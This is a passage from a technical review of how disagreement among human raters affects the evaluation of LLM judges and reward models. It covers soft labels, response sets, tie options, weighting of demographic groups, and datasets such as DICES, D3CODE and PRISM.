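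| Thought-provoking | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the largest models often do worse than medium-sized ones when people disagree. In both families, this is true only of the question about intolerance. The largest Qwen model was the best of its family on the other two questions, and the largest Gemma model was slightly ahead on the last. More strikingly, all six models did poorly on entertainment. For comparison, a model that answered "yes" half the time on every post would have a squared error of at most 0.25.

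Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked whether LLMs are less certain about texts on which people disagree. Three to five people had labelled each of 2,000 Reddit comments with any of 28 categories, such as gratitude, annoyance or neutral. The researchers collected 40 answers per comment from each of GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The correlation between the entropy of a model's answers and the entropy of the human labels was only 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller model trained on the same kind of labelled comments reached 0.47.

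With so few raters per comment, human entropy is noisy, which lowers every correlation. But the small model's result shows that there was still room for improvement. The four LLMs are also small or inexpensive, so stronger ones might do better.

Qwen3-8B had the lowest Jensen–Shannon divergence of the four LLMs, at 0.45 compared with 0.56 to 0.59 for the others, but its entropy correlation was about the same as theirs. Inoshita and colleagues attribute its lower divergence to cautious answers, including frequent use of "neutral", which avoided large errors. Using labelled examples to adjust the models' outputs reduced the divergence by up to 14%, but all four still performed much worse than the small trained model.

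Running a judge many times measures how much its answers vary, which is different from how much people disagree. A judge can give the same answer 40 times and still predict correctly that 30% of people would disagree. Asking it to estimate what share of people would give each answer would test that ability directly.

### Noisy shares, preserved mistakes and single decisions

One objection to soft labels is that most datasets have too few ratings per item to estimate a distribution. If 70% of people prefer A, three raters will all agree 37% of the time, and the soft label will then show no disagreement.

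The effect on a test depends on the measure. Halpern and colleagues show that, with squared error, having only K raters adds the same amount to every model's expected error:

average over items of p*(1 − p*) / K

With squared error, sampling noise in the ratings doesn't change the expected ranking of models with fixed predictions. Testers can also estimate the error this noise adds and subtract it. If p is the observed share of an item's ratings that chose a given option, and K is the item's number of ratings, the average of p(1 − p)/(K − 1) across items is an unbiased estimate as long as every item has at least two ratings. Total variation has no such simple correction and needs more ratings per item.

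For training, the number of raters needed depends on the goal. In Kohli's experiment, soft labels from ten raters gave 87–95% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 raters gave. Identifying the most divisive items took about 20 to 50 raters.

A soft label also preserves mistakes along with opinions. If everyone prefers A but each rater misreports that preference 20% of the time, the soft label will approach 80–20, and a model that correctly gives A 100% will score worse than one that gives it 80%. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is an open problem. If repeat ratings show how often people misreport their view, testers can correct the observed share with Lam and Stork's formula. With a misreporting rate of 10%, an observed 80% becomes 87.5%. The correction assumes that misreporting is equally common on every item, which is unlikely.

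Soft labels also depend on which ratings researchers count. Bisharat and colleagues considered only comments that at least three of five raters called cyberbullying, and ignored "not cyberbullying" votes when calculating the shares. A comment that three raters called mild and two called "not cyberbullying" would therefore count as unanimously mild.

Finally, a developer often needs a single decision. A moderator must keep or remove a comment, and a chatbot usually gives one answer. A distribution can still inform that decision. For example, a moderator could remove comments that at least 30% of people would call severe, which isn't possible with only a majority label.

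A reward model can also abstain from uncertain comparisons. When the diffusion model of Wang and colleagues skipped the 30% of helpfulness comparisons on which it was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. An ordinary reward model could skip pairs with similar scores, so this result doesn't show that the full distribution is necessary. When the model had to judge every pair, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean reward improved the results by less than 0.4 percentage points.

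Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate language model on each reward function. The system could then show users several answers, pick the model that suits a user's stated preference, or pick a model at random in proportion to the weights. They accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested topics. Random selection makes it more important to remove mistakes from the ratings. If 30% of raters prefer an answer because they missed a false claim in it, a well-calibrated system could give users such an answer 30% of the time.

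## What if a rater would accept more than one answer?

A soft label records how many raters chose each option, but not how many would also have accepted the other one. Suppose a large group of people decides whether each of two comments is toxic. Half firmly consider the first toxic, and the other half firmly disagree. The second could be an insult or a joke between friends, so everyone thinks either answer is reasonable. The form allows only one, so they pick at random.

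| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "toxic" when they must pick one | 50% | 50% |
| Find "toxic" reasonable | 50% | 100% |
| Find "not toxic" reasonable | 50% | 100% |

Adding raters won't distinguish the two comments, because the ratings for both will stay split 50–50. But if a moderator's policy is to remove comments that at least 60% of people could reasonably call toxic, the moderator should keep the first and remove the second.

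Asking the same people again might help. They would repeat their answers about the first comment, and about half would change their answers about the second. But this fails if people settle doubtful cases by habit, for example by always answering "not toxic" when both answers seem reasonable.

### From response sets to forced choices

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on rating indeterminacy, describes a rater's response set, which contains every option the rater considers reasonable. A forced choice records only one of those options. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both.

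Let θ be the list of shares of raters who hold each response set for an item. A matrix F gives the probability that a rater with a particular response set picks each option when forced to choose. The forced-choice shares O are then

O = Fθ

For a yes-or-no question, this means

share who choose yes = (share who accept only yes) + f × (share who accept both)

where f is the probability that someone who accepts both answers picks yes. The full model also includes a second matrix for slips. It assumes that everyone with the same response set for an item has the same chance of picking each option, which may not be true of real raters.

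Suppose 40% of raters choose yes, and those who accept both answers choose yes half the time (f = 0.5). The share who accept both could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, so the share who find yes reasonable could be from 40% to 80%. If the tester doesn't know f, the upper limit rises to 100%.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, testers can recover θ from O only if the task is fully specified, meaning that no response set contains more than one option. For a yes-or-no question, the columns of F are (1, 0) for "only yes", (0, 1) for "only no", and (f, 1 − f) for "both", so the third column is a mixture of the first two. Moving raters from "both" to "only yes" and "only no" in the proportions f and 1 − f therefore leaves the forced choices unchanged. Testers can measure O more precisely by collecting more ratings, but they still can't tell which θ produced it.

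### Four ways to build the reference

Suppose 40% of people accept only "toxic", 50% accept only "not toxic", and 10% accept both but choose "not toxic" when forced. Guerdan and colleagues' framework gives four possible references for this item:

| Aggregation | What it records | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The most common forced choice | 0 | 1 |
| Soft | The share who chose each option | 0.4 | 0.6 |
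| Hard response set | Whether at least a share τ accept each option (here τ = 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Soft response set | The share who accept each option | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Accuracy and kappa use the hard label, and KL divergence uses the soft one. With a hard response set, a judge's verdict can count as correct if it is any of the accepted options. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the soft response set, scored by squared error:

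error on an item = Σ over options of (judge's acceptance share − people's acceptance share)²

The judge's acceptance share is how often its response set includes the option over repeated runs.

The example of two judges, Z and W, illustrates the difference. When a response set contains both options, the judges choose "toxic", while people choose "not toxic".

| | Only toxic | Only not toxic | Both | Choose toxic | Accept toxic | Accept not toxic |
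|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 60% |

W's response sets match the human ones exactly, but Z has the better KL divergence (0 compared with 0.02). Z's response sets differ from people's, and so does the way it chooses between two acceptable answers, and the two differences cancel out. Squared error on the response sets gives 0 for W and 0.17 for Z. (The paper gives 0.01 for Z because it lists Z's acceptance of the second option as 60%, but its other figures imply 100%.)

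### Eleven tasks and eight judges

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters on 11 rating tasks, which covered toxic comments, logical relations between sentences, the quality and accuracy of summaries, and chatbot conversations. They ran eight LLMs ten times per item with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a prompt asking for every reasonable option. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and none of the eight is current.

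They picked the best judge according to each agreement measure and tested it on two tasks. The first was content filtering, where the system removes an item if at least a share τ of its response sets include an option such as "toxic". The score is how often the judge's response sets and the human ones lead to the same decision. The second was estimating the share of all items that meet that threshold, and the score is the gap between the judge's estimate and the human one.

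In Guerdan and colleagues' toxicity example, the best judge ranked seventh of eight on forced-choice agreement, and the judge that ranked first performed 30% worse. In the published version, they used nine judges and found shortfalls of up to 31%. The effect is weaker in the example in their code repository, where the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice. It may also be smaller on ordinary comments, because the researchers picked comments on which raters disagreed.

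The judges differed in how they handled items with more than one reasonable answer. When they chose the negative option in rating a summary's fluency, some would also have accepted the positive one about 10% of the time, and others 53% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one direction of KL divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

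### The human response sets were modelled

The main limit of these experiments is that the datasets contained only forced choices from people. The researchers had to construct the human response sets using a parameter β, the probability that someone who chose the negative option would also accept the positive one. If a share s of raters chose "toxic", then

share who accept "toxic" = s + β(1 − s)

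With β = 0.3, a comment that 30% of raters called toxic has an acceptance share of 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 51%, so a moderator with a 50% threshold would remove it. With β = 0, the moderator would keep it.

Guerdan and colleagues varied β over the range they had measured in LLM judges, but β for human raters may fall outside it. Measures based on a single label per item picked worse judges even when β was small. KL divergence did nearly as well as the response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. So if few of the raters who say "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", testers lose little by using ordinary forced choices and comparing distributions. The paper is inconsistent about which direction of KL divergence works, with one favored in the main text and the other in an appendix caption. The code repository recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence for forced-choice data, which avoids this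 problem because it is symmetric.

The experiments also simplify by using the same β for every item in a task. Comments 1 and 2 would then both get an acceptance share of 50% + 0.5β, so the experiments leave out cases where items with equal splits have different response sets. With β = 0.3, requiring 50% of people to accept "toxic" is the same as requiring 29% to choose it. The experiments therefore mostly test what happens when people and judges favor different answers on doubtful items.

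The researchers also ran a simulation with 50 artificial judges in which response sets varied freely between items. All the measures did about equally well when people and judges leaned the same way on doubtful items. When they leaned in opposite directions, using the single-label measures led to worse choices of judge. This supports the paper's explanation, but not its estimate of how large the problem is in practice.

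The comparison also favors response sets because decisions in both jobs are based on them. That suits a moderator who wants to know whether people could reasonably find a comment toxic. But forced choices are the right reference for a developer who will run the judge with a forced-choice prompt and wants to predict which option most people would click.

There is some direct evidence that individual people notice multiple readings. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) found that individual raters could recognize ambiguity in pairs of sentences, and that ambiguity explained much of the variation in their labels. This doesn't show that β is large for toxicity or helpfulness, so testers would have to measure it for those tasks.

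### Adding a "tie" or a "maybe"

The simplest remedy is to add an option for raters who accept both answers. For a yes-or-no question, raters could be instructed to choose "maybe" whenever yes and no are both reasonable. Each set of answers a rater might accept then has its own option, so making raters pick one option loses no information about which answers they accept. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulation, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for picking a judge as three ratings per item without it.

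A "maybe" option adds little work for raters, but testers have to define it carefully and collect new ratings. Without a definition, raters could also use "maybe" to mean "I don't know" or "somewhat toxic". Even with a good definition, the developer has to decide what to do with an item that most people mark "maybe".

For preference pairs, the extra option is usually a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a median tie rate of 21.1% in Chatbot Arena votes among pairs of chatbots that won about equally often. Testers can drop ties or count each as half a win for both sides. If 40% of voters prefer A, 30% prefer B and 30% call it a tie, A's win rate is 57% with ties dropped and 55% with ties counted as half-wins.

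Whether to include ties often matters little when ranking chatbots. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzed about 1.8 million comparisons in which voters could choose "tie" or "both are bad". When it counted either vote as half a win for each side, the ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with ratings based only on votes for a winner. But the two votes mean different things to a developer who needs to know whether a response is good enough to use.

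A tie also doesn't show that two chatbots are equally capable. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes how arena rating systems move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a draw. Yet two chatbots will usually tie on a simple addition problem, even if they differ greatly on harder questions.

The Bradley–Terry formula leaves no room for ties, so testers need another formula to compare a reward model's predictions with human ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two older extensions, one of which is Davidson's:

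P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_A λ_B) / [λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B)]

Here λ is the exponential of a response's score, and ν controls how common ties are. With ν = 0.5, the chance of a tie is 33% when the scores are equal, 24% when they differ by 2, and 12% when they differ by 4. If ν is fixed, this chance depends only on the gap between the scores. The gap is zero when half of raters strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, and also when every rater is indifferent, so the formula predicts the same tie rate in both cases.

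Developers also need human data to fit such a model. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lacked real human ratings with ties and describes collecting them as expensive and slow. MultiPref now provides some, since its raters could say that neither response was better.

An LLM judge with a tie option may call ties where people see a clear winner. In *GenArena* (2026), which evaluates image generation, a judge did this on nearly 40% of the pairs where people saw a clear winner, and its accuracy on those pairs was only 54.9%. A judge that scores responses separately can also give equal scores to responses it would tell apart in a direct comparison. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave equal scores to 59.8% of 7,000 pairs but called only 3.9% ties when it compared the responses directly. On 3,662 pairs with equal scores but a better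 response according to the reference, direct comparison named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. Before treating a judge's ties as real, testers should check that they fall on the same pairs as human ties.

### Asking for every acceptable answer

Testers can also ask raters to tick every option they find reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this may be easier than a forced choice when there are only two or three options, because raters don't have to struggle to pick one. With more options, raters have more to consider, and the number of possible response sets grows quickly, reaching 31 for a five-point scale. The researchers had only eight ratings per summary, so they reduced the five-point scale to two categories. Their framework doesn't cover continuous scales.

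Some raters will stop after ticking one option. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who labelled only 184 of 1,677 items with an emotion and very rarely added a second. It's hard to know whether such a rater rejected the other labels or never considered them. Asking for a separate yes or no on each option would settle this, but each item would take longer.

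Response sets also need their own measures of agreement because, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, the usual ones assume that each rater gives one label. Testers can calculate agreement separately for each option, or choose a distance between whole sets and use it in Krippendorff's alpha. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, four people validated the labels on 50 shared examples, with kappas of 0.65 for "implies", 0.62 for "contradicts" and 0.44 for "neither". People can therefore agree reasonably well on which answers are acceptable, though less well on "neither".

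Raters' mistakes may do limited harm when the goal is only to choose a judge. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, random mistakes in people's response sets hardly changed the ranking of judges by squared error. But mistakes that mostly favored one option biased estimates of how common a property was.

### Rating a small sample both ways

A tester who already has forced choices can collect response sets for a small sample. In Guerdan and colleagues' method, the tester takes about 100 items and asks one rater per item for both a forced choice and a response set. For each forced choice, the tester then calculates how often raters gave each response set, and applies those rates to the full dataset.

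Suppose 60 of the 100 raters choose "not toxic", and 18 of those 60 would also accept "toxic". The estimate of β is 18/60 = 0.30, with a 95% range of roughly 0.18 to 0.42. For a comment that 30% of raters called toxic, this means an estimated 51% would accept "toxic", with a range of 43% to 59%. A hundred double ratings are cheap to collect, but they leave decisions on borderline comments uncertain.

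In the experiments, this method picked judges almost as good as those picked with the true β. (The main text says it used 100 double ratings, while the appendix says 200.) But the double ratings were also simulated, with the same β for every item, as the method assumes. In real data, β may vary a lot between items. Suppose half the raters choose "toxic" for each of two comments. Of those who choose "not toxic", none would also accept "toxic" for comment 1, but all would for comment 2. Pooling the comments gives β = 0.5 and an estimated 75% who would accept "toxic" for each, when the true shares are 50% and 100%. The average is right, but a moderator who removes comments above a 60% threshold would wrongly remove comment 1. Testers who need accurate estimates for individual items have to collect response sets for those items.

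A tester who can't collect new ratings can recalculate the results for a range of β values. If the same judge wins at every plausible value, the missing response sets probably don't matter much. If the winner changes between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a hundred double ratings may not be enough to identify the winner, since in the example above they left a range of possible β values more than twice that wide.

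## Whose ratings count, and how can groups of raters be represented?

Ratings come from the people the testers recruited, and other people might have chosen differently. Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B. Eighty come from one group, in which 70% prefer A, and 20 come from another, in which 10% prefer A. A gets 56 + 2 = 58 votes and wins. If the testers weight the two groups equally, A's share is (70% + 10%) / 2 = 40%, and B wins with 60%. A wins only if the first group has more than two thirds of the total weight.

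Recruiting 1,000 people in the same proportions would only measure the 58% more precisely. The testers have to decide how much each group's ratings count. The table shows the main options, assuming that 60% of the system's users belong to the first group.

| Reference | Result | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The panel as recruited | A wins with 58% | Each recruited rater counts equally |
| Weighted to the users | B wins with 54% | Each user counts equally |
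| Groups weighted equally | B wins with 60% | Each group counts equally, whatever its size |
| Separate reference for each group | A for one group, B for the other | Group differences matter, but their relative weight is left open |
| Lowest group score | B, which 30% of the first group accept; only 10% of the second prefer A | The worst-served group comes first |
| Personal references | Each person's own choice | Each person sets the standard for their own answers |
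| Chosen jury | Depends on the jurors | Whoever picks the jurors decides how much each view counts |

### Weighting to a target population

To estimate what a population would choose, testers multiply each group's result by its share of that population and add up:

p = Σ (group's share of the population) × (share of the group that prefers A)

They can get the same result by weighting each rater by the group's population share divided by its panel share. With the 60–40 user base, each rater in the first group gets a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and each rater in the second gets 0.40/0.20 = 2. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common approximation for the effective number of raters is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 100² / (80 × 0.75² + 20 × 2²) = 80. Giving the two groups equal total weight would reduce it to 64.

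The main value judgement is which population the ratings should represent. A chatbot company might choose its current users, the users it hopes to attract, or everyone its product affects. Weighting also assumes that the recruited members of a group resemble the rest of it, which may be false if, say, the only older raters are people who do paid tasks online.

Testers may not know the right weights either. Public statistics often give age, education and religion separately, and multiplying the shares to estimate the size of each combined group assumes that these traits are independent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this assumption in *Demographic Pluralism*, where they predicted national survey answers by having language models generate several opinions for each demographic group. Of the three ways they combined the groups, equal weighting came closest to the real answers overall, but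 it beat population weighting by less than 0.01 in Jensen–Shannon distance.

This result is surprising because population weights should best predict national opinion if the estimates for each group are accurate. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with more weight, which helps explain it. Since the opinions were simulated, the result gives little reason to abandon population weights for real raters.

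Equal weighting protects small groups, but the result depends on how the testers draw the groups. If they split the first group in two by age, and 70% of each half prefer A, three equally weighted groups give A 50%. If they split it in three the same way, A wins with 55%. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) makes the same point about systems that combine several perspectives: dividing one perspective into two can increase its influence even if no one's opinion changes.

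### Scoring each group separately

Testers can postpone the choice of weights by scoring a model against each group separately. This also reveals errors that cancel out when the groups are pooled. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its pooled prediction of 50% is correct, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6.

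A developer who can release only one model still needs a rule for choosing it. Picking the model whose lowest group score is highest prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it can leave the other groups worse off. A developer following this rule would choose a model that scores 61% with every group over one that scores 60% with one group and 90% with all the others.

The lowest score is also sensitive to noise. Suppose a model truly scores 70% with each of eight groups, and each estimate has a standard error of five points, with errors independent across groups. The lowest of the eight estimates will be about 63% on average. Adding more groups or using fewer raters in each would lower it further, so testers should compare models on the same groups and report the uncertainty.

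### Personal references and chosen juries

With personal references, testers score a model's prediction for each person against that person's own ratings. This suits a chatbot that can adapt to its user but is less suitable when one decision applies to everyone, such as whether to remove a comment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) also warns that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's.

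Personal references need many ratings from each person. The median rater in PRISM made 19 comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, where the median rater made 67. With that many comparisons, a model's rate of agreement with one person has a standard error of up to 0.11 in PRISM and 0.06 in Community Alignment. Averages over many people are much more precise, but errors of this size make it hard to tell which individuals a model serves badly.

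A jury combines personal models into one decision. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a system in which each juror is a reward model fitted to one person's choices. Juror n's score for a response is a weighted sum of a few reward functions v₁, v₂ and so on that all jurors share:

rₙ(x, y) = Σ wₙₖ × vₖ(x, y)

The shared functions come from a large dataset, so adding a juror only requires estimating that person's weights wₙₖ. Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough. The jurors rank several candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner.

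The voting rule can matter as much as the choice of jurors. Suppose nine jurors rank three responses:

| Jurors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 3 | Q | R | P |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

P has the most first choices. Under instant runoff voting, R is eliminated first, its two jurors' votes go to Q, and Q beats P by 5 to 4. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, R wins with 11 points, while P and Q get 8 each.

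Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because language models often produce near-duplicate responses, which would split the vote if only first choices were counted. In a trial with simulated people holding the moral values of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, changing the jury's members or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

A jury is useful because other people can see and challenge these choices. Developers who train one reward model on everyone's ratings make the same choices implicitly, through the mix of raters and the training formula. But each juror is only a prediction of what a person would choose, so a representative jury can still get its members' views wrong.

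### Datasets that identify their raters

Testers can use these methods only if a dataset records who gave each rating. The two datasets from the budget simulations described earlier do: *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers safety, and *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers offensiveness. PRISM and Community Alignment also do, and they contain preferences between chatbot responses.

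| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Raters per item | Details about raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 350 conversations | 123 | 123 | Gender, age, ethnicity |
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments | 4,309 | At least 24 | Country, gender, age, moral values |
| PRISM | 68,371 responses | 1,500 | 1 | Detailed personal profile |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Country, gender, age, ethnicity |

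The DICES figures are for the dataset's smaller, more balanced part, in which US raters judged conversations where someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo and colleagues planned 12 groups of ten raters, one for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. They later excluded 19 people for poor-quality work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

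In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and using their labels as the reference instead of the crowd's majority would change 34% of the labels. The experts chose "unsafe" where the crowd chose "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse on 4%. The experts also write guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying a stricter policy rather than noticing dangers that others missed.

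D3CODE covers 21 countries in eight regions, with at least three raters from each region per comment. Davani and colleagues show comments, including one about transgender athletes, that four regions labelled offensive and four did not. Such examples are weak evidence of regional differences. If opinion on a comment were evenly divided within every region, and three people from each region voted, the eight regional majorities would split 4–4 about 27% of the time by chance.

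In PRISM, people from 75 countries chatted with 21 language models and scored the responses. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the data to study personalisation and notes that few datasets have the features needed for this. PRISM includes a sample of 300 people from the UK and another of 300 from the US, both matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. But participants wrote their own prompts, so testers usually can't compare how two groups rated the same response.

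Researchers can compare which chatbots each group preferred. In Kirk and colleagues' data, one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues then tested how the choice of raters affects other people. They repeatedly drew a sample of raters, picked the chatbot that sample rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited everyone else. In the US data, samples of men made worse choices for the population than mixed samples of the same size. Samples of 100 white people seemed to make slightly better choices than mixed samples for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white. When the most popular chatbot was shown with up to three others, it was the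 person's top choice only 45% of the time.

A diverse panel can also seem to agree because the responses it rates are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a chatbot comforting someone after a loss. Some people would want it to mention their faith and others would not, but raters can't express that difference if every candidate response is secular. When the researchers sampled four responses independently from a model, the set included one reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Community Alignment uses responses generated this way.

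### Are demographic categories the right groups?

Demographic categories are practical to use. Recruiters can ask about age or country in seconds, public statistics supply population weights, and reporting results by group can show when a model fails one of them. Aroyo and colleagues use the categories as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly.

The main argument against them is that people within a group differ a lot. In the opening example, the groups are 60 percentage points apart, yet group membership explains only 24% of the variance in votes (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.058, out of a total of 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244). A system that followed the majority of each person's group would still be wrong for 30% of the first group.

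Real groups are often much closer together. In D3CODE, depending on the region, chance-corrected agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 between people in the same region and 0.09 to 0.11 with people elsewhere. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about chatbot responses and found wide differences in values within every country. Davani and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues that argues against modelling raters by group.

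Grouping D3CODE's raters by their values, as measured by a questionnaire on morality, didn't identify like-minded people more consistently than grouping them by region. Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six clusters based on their answers. One cluster was more distinctive than any region, with agreement of 0.18 among its members and 0.12 with outsiders. But in another, members agreed with each other less (0.07) than with outsiders (0.10).

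The choice of demographic categories is also a value judgement, because testers can't detect differences between groups they didn't record. D3CODE contains no information on caste or sexual orientation, partly because some details are sensitive and some categories matter only in certain regions. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that demographic labels are best used to define and audit a reference population, without assuming that each group has one typical view. That seems right, because a low score with older raters is worth investigating but would be a poor reason to give every older user the same answer.

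### How many raters does each group need?

Suppose testers compare the shares of two groups that prefer A on one item, with n raters in each. The standard error of the gap is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' true shares. It is largest when both are 50%.

| Raters in each group | Largest standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | Too few for a useful margin |
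| 10 | 0.22 | ±0.44 |
| 100 | 0.07 | ±0.14 |

The plan for DICES was to have ten raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. With groups that small, even an observed gap of 40 percentage points between two groups on one conversation could be due to chance.

Pooling across items gives a much better estimate of the average gap, but less than the number of ratings suggests when the same people rate many items. Let S be the variance in raters' general strictness and E the remaining variance in their ratings. If each group has n raters, and they all rate the same N items, the variance of the average gap on those items is

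2S/n + 2E/(nN)

With S = 0.04 and E = 0.21, ten raters per group give a standard error of 0.22 when they judge one item, 0.096 for 35 items and 0.090 for 350. If all 3,500 ratings per group came from different people, the standard error would be 0.012. With 100 raters per group judging all 350 items, it would be 0.03. Once the raters have judged a few dozen items, recruiting more people reduces the standard error far more than adding items does.

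An average gap between groups can also hide disagreement. Suppose 65% of one group and 35% of the other prefer A on half the items, and the shares are reversed on the rest. The average gap is 0, although the groups differ by 30 percentage points on every item. Testers can detect this by averaging the squared gaps and subtracting the sampling noise in each group's share, as with soft labels. With ten raters per group, the squared gaps would average about 0.136, of which about 0.046 is sampling noise. The remaining 0.09 is the square of the true gap, 0.3.

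This shows that the groups disagree, but not reliably on which items. For estimates on single items, testers can use partial pooling, which moves each group's observed share towards the overall share:

estimate = overall share + λ × (group's share − overall share)

λ = T / (T + s²)

Here T is the variance of the differences between groups' true shares and the overall share, which testers estimate from all the items, and s² is the sampling variance of the group's share. Suppose T = 0.01, so that a group's true share typically differs from the overall share by ten percentage points. If 8 of 10 people in a group prefer A, compared with 50% overall, s² is about 0.025, λ is 0.29, and the estimate is 59%. If 80 of 100 people in the group prefer A, the estimate is 74%.

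Partial pooling reduces the average error but hides real differences. If a small group's true figure on one unusual item is 80%, the method will give an estimate close to the overall figure. Testers who care about particular items, such as slurs against that group, need to recruit more of its members.

### Which groups do reward models match?

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with the opinions of different groups. One source of these opinions was OpinionQA, which contains answers from people in 60 overlapping demographic groups to 493 US survey questions. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Yang converted the scores into shares using the exponential formula that Bradley–Terry uses for pairs. The alignment score is 1 minus the scaled distance between these shares and the share of the group that chose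 each answer, so 1 is a perfect match.

How closely a model matched people depended mostly on the model. On questions built from PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But models tended to match the same groups well or poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well. Telling the models which group to represent hardly helped, and most did better without such instructions.

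The models in these results may not share the opinions of the groups they match best. A reward model that gives all answers similar scores will produce nearly equal shares, which resemble the answers of any divided group. On a yes-or-no question, shares of 50–50 have an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 55–45 and only 0.60 with one that splits 90–10. Several such models would also rank the groups in the same order. Comparing each model with one that always gives equal shares would help to show whether a match reflects shared opinions or just similar scores for all answers. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might give different results.

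Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) use the term "group fairness" differently in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They count a reward model as fair if its average score is about the same for every group, and their groups are researchers in eight fields, such as physics and economics. They collected the titles and abstracts of 2,000 papers per field. Eight reward models then scored each real abstract as the response to a prompt asking for an abstract with that title. All eight models failed the test, with significant differences between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

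The benchmark contains no ratings by physicists or economists, so it can't measure agreement with either. A model could have equal averages in both fields while ranking responses as physicists would and contradicting every economist. It could also agree perfectly with both groups and still fail the test, because adding five points to every response to a physics prompt would raise the physics average without changing which response scores higher. The averages matter if a developer keeps only training examples above a fixed score, since that could remove more examples from some fields than from others. Even then, Song and colleagues assume that the abstracts are equal in quality, and they may not be.

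Wu and Bodhwani surveyed work on representing diverse preferences that was public by October 14, 2026. Of 70 works, 29 specified both a goal and a real human reference. Because some had several goals or references, these 29 works produced 38 entries: 17 for countries or regions, 14 for subgroups and 7 for whole populations. A study counts under subgroups only if it compares a model with a subgroup's own judgements, so mentioning demographic traits in a prompt isn't enough. The counts don't show whether those subgroups had enough raters, and Wu and Bodhwani recommend that studies report the size of each group and the uncertainty of its results.

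## Can LLM judgements reduce the number of human ratings needed?

Collecting enough human ratings from every group is expensive, and an LLM can rate thousands of items at a small fraction of the cost. Even an LLM judge that is too biased to replace human raters can reduce the number of human ratings needed to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer one chatbot to another. The reduction is usually well under half.

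### Correcting the judge with a random sample

In a two-stage design, the LLM rates all N items and people rate a random n of them. The tester then calculates

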